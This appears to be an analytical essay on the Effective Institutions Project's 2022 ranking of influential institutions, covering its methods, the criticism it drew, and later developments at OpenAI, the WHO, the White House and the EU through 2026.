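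The database was not a representative sample of expert opinion. Aird wanted it to be a "living document" that anyone interested in reducing existential risk could help build. People who think a risk is high are more likely to study it and publish an estimate. The Effective Institutions Project warned that having too many researchers in the database who were unusually pessimistic about AI would affect its results.

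Estimates of AI risk also differ a lot depending on who gives them. Aird commented on *Existential risk from AI survey results* that its figures seemed notably higher than those of the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Toby Ord. He added that most such estimates are not directly comparable, and that Carlsmith's covered only one type of AI catastrophe before 2070. Anyone combining numbers like these by eye has to decide which to trust, and the team did not explain how it decided. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* recommends wider use of structured methods for questioning experts, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds. It also criticizes researchers for relying on poorly made estimates when sounder ones exist.

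The reader who worked in AI governance asked whether the number of AI institutions on the list reflected the method or the choice of experts. The experts are an unlikely cause, since the survey asked them only about power. Moss advised against reading too much into the pattern. Moss thought that, apart from OpenAI and DeepMind, the list mostly showed that institutions that are powerful anyway will also be important for governing AI.

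That is convincing for the White House and Congress, which would be on most people's lists whatever they thought of AI. It is less convincing for Alphabet, which was on the hundred-year list mainly because it owns DeepMind. If the team had used lower estimates of AI risk, the US government bodies would probably have stayed near the top while the AI laboratories fell.

### The spreadsheet and the case for modelling

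The post did not originally include the model. A reader, MathiasKB, was uncomfortable changing any views based on calculations that nobody outside the team could see, and thought the model was more valuable than its conclusions. Moss offered to send the spreadsheet to anyone who asked but hesitated to publish it before documenting it properly, in case people shared it without the context in the post. Another reader suggested having an outside evaluator examine it. Moss then decided to make the spreadsheet public because interest was stronger than expected.

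Moss also argued that trust in the numbers was not a major crux, since the survey results and the descriptions of institutions did not depend on the model. This understates the model's role. The team chose the thirteen institutions by their scores, and the 70% figure and the comparison with GiveWell also depended on the model.

The reader who worked in AI governance doubted that the team should have built a model. This reader argued that quantitative models are useful when people know which differences between institutions matter, can measure them and have good reasons for weighting them. The team mostly lacked that knowledge about capacity for change, which was critical to the ranking. A qualitative judgement might have been just as good and taken much less time.

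Moss called this "a totally fair observation" and admitted considering dropping the model and publishing only the survey, but kept it because trying different numbers had shown how robust the results were to different assumptions. Moss expected better information to change the main conclusions, but would be "moderately surprised" if the changes made the analysis look silly. The Effective Institutions Project had defended numbers on similar grounds in 2021, arguing that the likely alternative was an even fuzzier impression based entirely on intuition.

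This is a good argument for writing guesses down, because a reader like David can then find the row for the president's office and dispute it, but it gives less reason to trust the ranking. The Effective Institutions Project explained that the team had lacked the time to settle its disagreements about basic assumptions, such as how much anyone can influence a typical large institution, so it had concentrated on making sure that the relative rankings "made sense and were defensible". If the team adjusted its estimates until the order looked right, the order partly reflects the intuitions that the model was supposed to improve on.

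## What happened after 2022

Readers of the analysis asked how anyone would influence Amazon or the US president's office, and what reformers would try to change there. One asked which strategies were the most tractable and neglected, and why the people already lobbying these institutions had missed them. Moss put off specific interventions until later in 2022.

Until then, Moss recommended building general capacities, such as a detailed understanding of how an institution works internally, rather than betting on one route to influence. Institutions are often easiest to change when a lot about them has to change anyway, as during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a narrow plan can easily fail if circumstances shift.

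This is sensible advice, but it doesn't explain what other lobbyists had missed. The chemical engineer pointed out that people already spend billions of dollars trying to influence some of the thirteen institutions, but thought a small group with a focused campaign could still have an important effect. That is most plausible on subjects few others lobby about, which in 2022 probably included the risk of an AI catastrophe.

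### Four ideas and the "system-centered" approach

The Effective Institutions Project offered four speculative examples: the "future generations" caucus in Congress, the better-informed Alphabet board, the National Security Council unit for new technologies, and help for the World Health Organization in carrying out recommendations from the independent evaluation of its COVID-19 response.

These are goals more than plans. The World Health Organization example is the most developed, because the evaluators had already written down what they wanted the organization to do. For the other three, the project did not specify who would act, what the work would cost or how it might backfire.

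The project also discussed how reformers should choose their targets, and saw drawbacks in each kind of specialist. "Issue-centered" groups know one subject well, such as nuclear security, but officials with broader responsibilities may distrust them as a narrow interest. "Audience-centered" groups can become very influential with one audience, such as the politicians of one country, but have little relevance elsewhere. Nobody coordinates these groups, so some powerful institutions get little attention. "Product-centered" groups promote one tool, such as prediction markets or a voting reform, to everybody, and often end up working with whoever wants it most.

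One reader asked whether a "system-centered" reformer, with no preferred issue, audience or tool, would study an organization's structure, needs and incentives before proposing a remedy, instead of telling it at the outset that it needs forecasting. Moss said that was basically right, and added that reformers should first check whether the institution's priorities match society's.

The same reader knew performance psychology, where people who work alone specialize because they lack the resources to try several approaches, and wondered whether the project would keep experts in many methods on call. Moss mostly expected it not to run programmes, at least in the near term. Instead, it would find money through its contacts with funders and people through careers organizations such as 80,000 Hours, then use its network of experts to support existing campaigns or start new ones. This plan addresses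 the staffing concern, but it makes the project an adviser whose results depend on other people's campaigns.

### The Innovation Fund and the second edition

In April 2022 the Effective Institutions Project was recruiting staff and a panel of institutional scholars, and it planned to publish its first funding and career recommendations by the end of the year. On 19 December it announced the Innovation Fund, a pilot scheme to make grants and refer other opportunities to donors, with the first decisions due by the end of January. By then it had identified nearly 200 opportunities and completed preliminary evaluations of 45.

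Any project could qualify if its plan involved at least one important institution acting differently. The fund looked for very large potential benefits and a clear account of how the grantee would bring them about. It gave the example of a collective action problem in some industry. Paying postdoctoral researchers to publish articles about the problem would be an unclear way to solve it. A clearer plan would bring the relevant companies together and try to get them to sign an agreement that solved it, using a facilitation technique that had worked in high-stakes negotiations. The most promising proposals went through the specific-strategy model.

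The fund was most interested in audience-centered work, particularly at the institutions the ranking had highlighted. It also redefined "system-centered" work as building up and coordinating the field of people who do the other kinds of work. A comparison across sectors may help a donor choose the National Security Council, but changing the council takes people who know it well, which is a good reason to prefer audience-centered grantees. Still, in March the project had presented the system-centered approach as having few if any precedents, and by December it mainly wanted to fund a kind of reform it had described as already common.

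Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the fund chose, because it respected grantees' wishes for secrecy by default and planned to publish only some of its recommendations, if any. It also intended to be slightly risk-averse in its first round, to test its judgements about risk before backing riskier work.

The project had planned a second edition of the ranking for winter 2022-23, and Moss told a reader that work on it was about to begin. The EA Forum's list of the project's posts does not include a second edition.

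### The turn towards AI

By 2024 the project was spending most of its resources on AI governance. It told donors on the website of Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, that AI governance had been a core focus since the project was founded in 2021. AI governance seems less central in its early publications. The case studies in the 2021 framework were about the US Food and Drug Administration and Zürich's foreign aid, and Moss had warned readers of the 2022 ranking not to conclude that only AI institutions mattered.

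*Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, by Founders Pledge, describes a group that mostly connected people and advised donors. The project put AI laboratories in touch with safety researchers, tried to build coalitions between factions that disagreed about AI, and commissioned reports on how particular institutions, such as the National Security Council, could prepare. It also ran a workshop with the forecasting platform Metaculus and the AI Objectives Institute for funders who planned to give hundreds of millions of dollars to AI research and advocacy in 2024. It was preparing a six-session course on AI with the donor network Forward Global.

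Founders Pledge believed that the project had "the potential to affect the decisions of major actors in AI". It knew of no other organization trying to engage large mainstream donors and get the separate camps of AI funders talking to each other. These are reasons to expect influence, but the assessment does not name an institution that made a different decision because of the project's work, which is the project's goal.

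In *Effective Institutions Project AI governance work*, Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year, $400,000 grant to the project for fundraising, advice to philanthropists, research and outreach. It filed the grant under building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks, which fits the project's role as an adviser.

The project also kept working on other subjects. In April 2024 the Hewlett Foundation gave it $350,000 for a one-year project called Revitalizing American Governance. The Packard Foundation gave $150,000 for the same project that year and $150,000 in general support in 2025, according to the foundation's *Effective Institutions Project Inc*. The two 2024 grants for American governance totaled $500,000, more than Open Philanthropy's entire two-year grant for AI. All four grants total $1.05 million, about one-hundredth of the hypothetical budget for a single institution in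 the 2022 model.

Tyler John, the Effective Institutions Project's senior AI programme officer, manages a separate fund for donors worried about AI. The project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* lists five areas for grants: research on making AI follow instructions reliably, technology to stop dangerous capabilities spreading and to verify treaties, defences against AI-enabled pandemics, measures to prevent concentrations of power, and talent and infrastructure for the other four. In the 2022 ranking's terms, the fund is issue-centered, because it starts from the problem of advanced AI rather than from a list of powerful organizations. Some of its grants might well affect the ranked institutions, since auditing AI models means auditing the companies that make them.

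The 2022 post promised a "global observatory" for opportunities to improve institutions, and that idea continues in the project's research. The Effective Institutions Project later used almost the same phrase to describe itself to donors. It launched its newsletter with *Introducing The Observatory*. The newsletter draws on what the project calls the core of its work, which is monitoring what key institutions do and interpreting it for everyone else.

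### Changes in which institutions mattered

The thirteen institutions changed a great deal in the meantime. Several of the changes bear on whether the team had judged their importance correctly.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The Effective Institutions Project had warned that its reason for leaving Google off the hundred-year list could easily change, and thirteen months later it did. The merger made Google more important on the hundred-year view and made it harder to treat DeepMind, Google and Alphabet as separate entries. Its effect on openness to change is less clear. People at DeepMind who cared about safety were now closer to Google's products but had lost some of the independence that the team wanted to protect.

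Anthropic is the most obvious omission. The company was about a year old in March 2022, and the analysis mentioned it only as where several of OpenAI's safety researchers had gone. By October 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) had named it alongside OpenAI as one of two AI giants whose stock market flotations would create the world's largest charitable organizations. The team could hardly have known which start-up would grow, but its method also gave it little chance of finding one, because it surveyed experts about which institutions were already powerful. It hoped that later editions would study how new institutions gain importance.

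Moss expected funders to score low because they are usually a step away from the decisions that matter most. Olson's forecast also complicates this reasoning, because a foundation that owns a large part of an AI company may be much closer to those decisions.

The European Union did roughly what the analysis had predicted. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its requirements for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The EU was not quite the first government to act, since China's interim rules for generative AI services had taken effect in August 2023. How much the EU's rules matter outside Europe depends on whether foreign companies change what they do. Several leading American developers signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act. Meta refused in July 2025, which fits the 2022 description of a company that accepts outside pressure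 as part of doing business.

The team had expected the next few years to be a favourable time to reform the World Health Organization. In May 2022, two months after the post, member states agreed to raise their membership fees in stages until the fees covered half of the organization's core budget. This change, which came without a $100 million campaign by effective altruists, addressed one of the weaknesses in the team's profile, the organization's dependence on donors who restrict how it spends their money.

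The World Health Organization lost its largest funder when the United States withdrew. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. Member states cut the planned budget for 2026-27 by about a fifth. Trump had begun the same process in 2020 before President Biden cancelled it, so the team could have seen the risk when it wrote its profile. The organization still works with nearly every other government, but a reformer who had spent the decade improving its management would have had far fewer resources by the end.

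### Tests of openness to change

OpenAI provides the best evidence on openness to change. The analysis had predicted that OpenAI would be unusually receptive to feedback, partly because of ties such as Helen Toner's seat on the board. On 17 November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

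In the terms of the profile prompts, OpenAI's board had ultimate authority but turned out to have too little practical authority. "Ostensibly governed" described the nonprofit's position well, and the team should have given that description more weight. The episode is weaker evidence about what a patient, well-planned effort could have done, because the directors acted suddenly and explained themselves badly.

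OpenAI later proved open to change, but state officials with legal powers achieved more than a board member with the right connections had. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October the business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors. It has also become a large grantmaker, and OpenAI has described hiring a head of AI for civil society and philanthropy to help charities use the technology.

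Events at the White House have supported the reader's objection that the next administration can undo a reform. President Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI in October 2023, after months of work by officials and advisers, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

Under Biden, the National Security Council led work on a national security memorandum about AI, published in October 2024, much as the Effective Institutions Project had imagined. In May 2025 the Trump administration put more than a hundred of the council's staff on leave, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, took over as acting national security adviser. The council probably became less important as its staff shrank. The project had counted the council's flexibility as a strength, but a president can use that flexibility to shrink the council as well as to give it new tasks.

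Access has also become harder, however useful Moss's LinkedIn connections were in 2022. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI. The Effective Institutions Project has mainstream funders and contacts, so the hostility may not cut off all its access, but the model's assumption about social distance from effective altruism now counts heavily against the president's office.

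These cases show that an institution's openness can change completely within one presidential term, which is a problem for a model that used a single tractability score for each institution over the next hundred years. The cases don't show what a well-designed $100 million effort would have achieved, because nobody is known to have made one.

### Readership

The landscape analysis had a modest readership on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it received 97 points and 25 comments. The 2020 announcement of the working group had received 160 points, the 2021 framework 86, and the Innovation Fund 35 with no comments. The analysis's lead author, posting as IanDavidMoss, complained that it was demotivating when a post reflecting "five months and hundreds of hours of work" left the front page within a day, while a link that took five minutes to post could attract more engagement. Moss did not name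 the post, but the description fits the analysis.

The list still got some attention after discussion of it had faded. A later Forum commenter who recommended the project said it had not posted there in a while, then repeated all thirteen names on the list.
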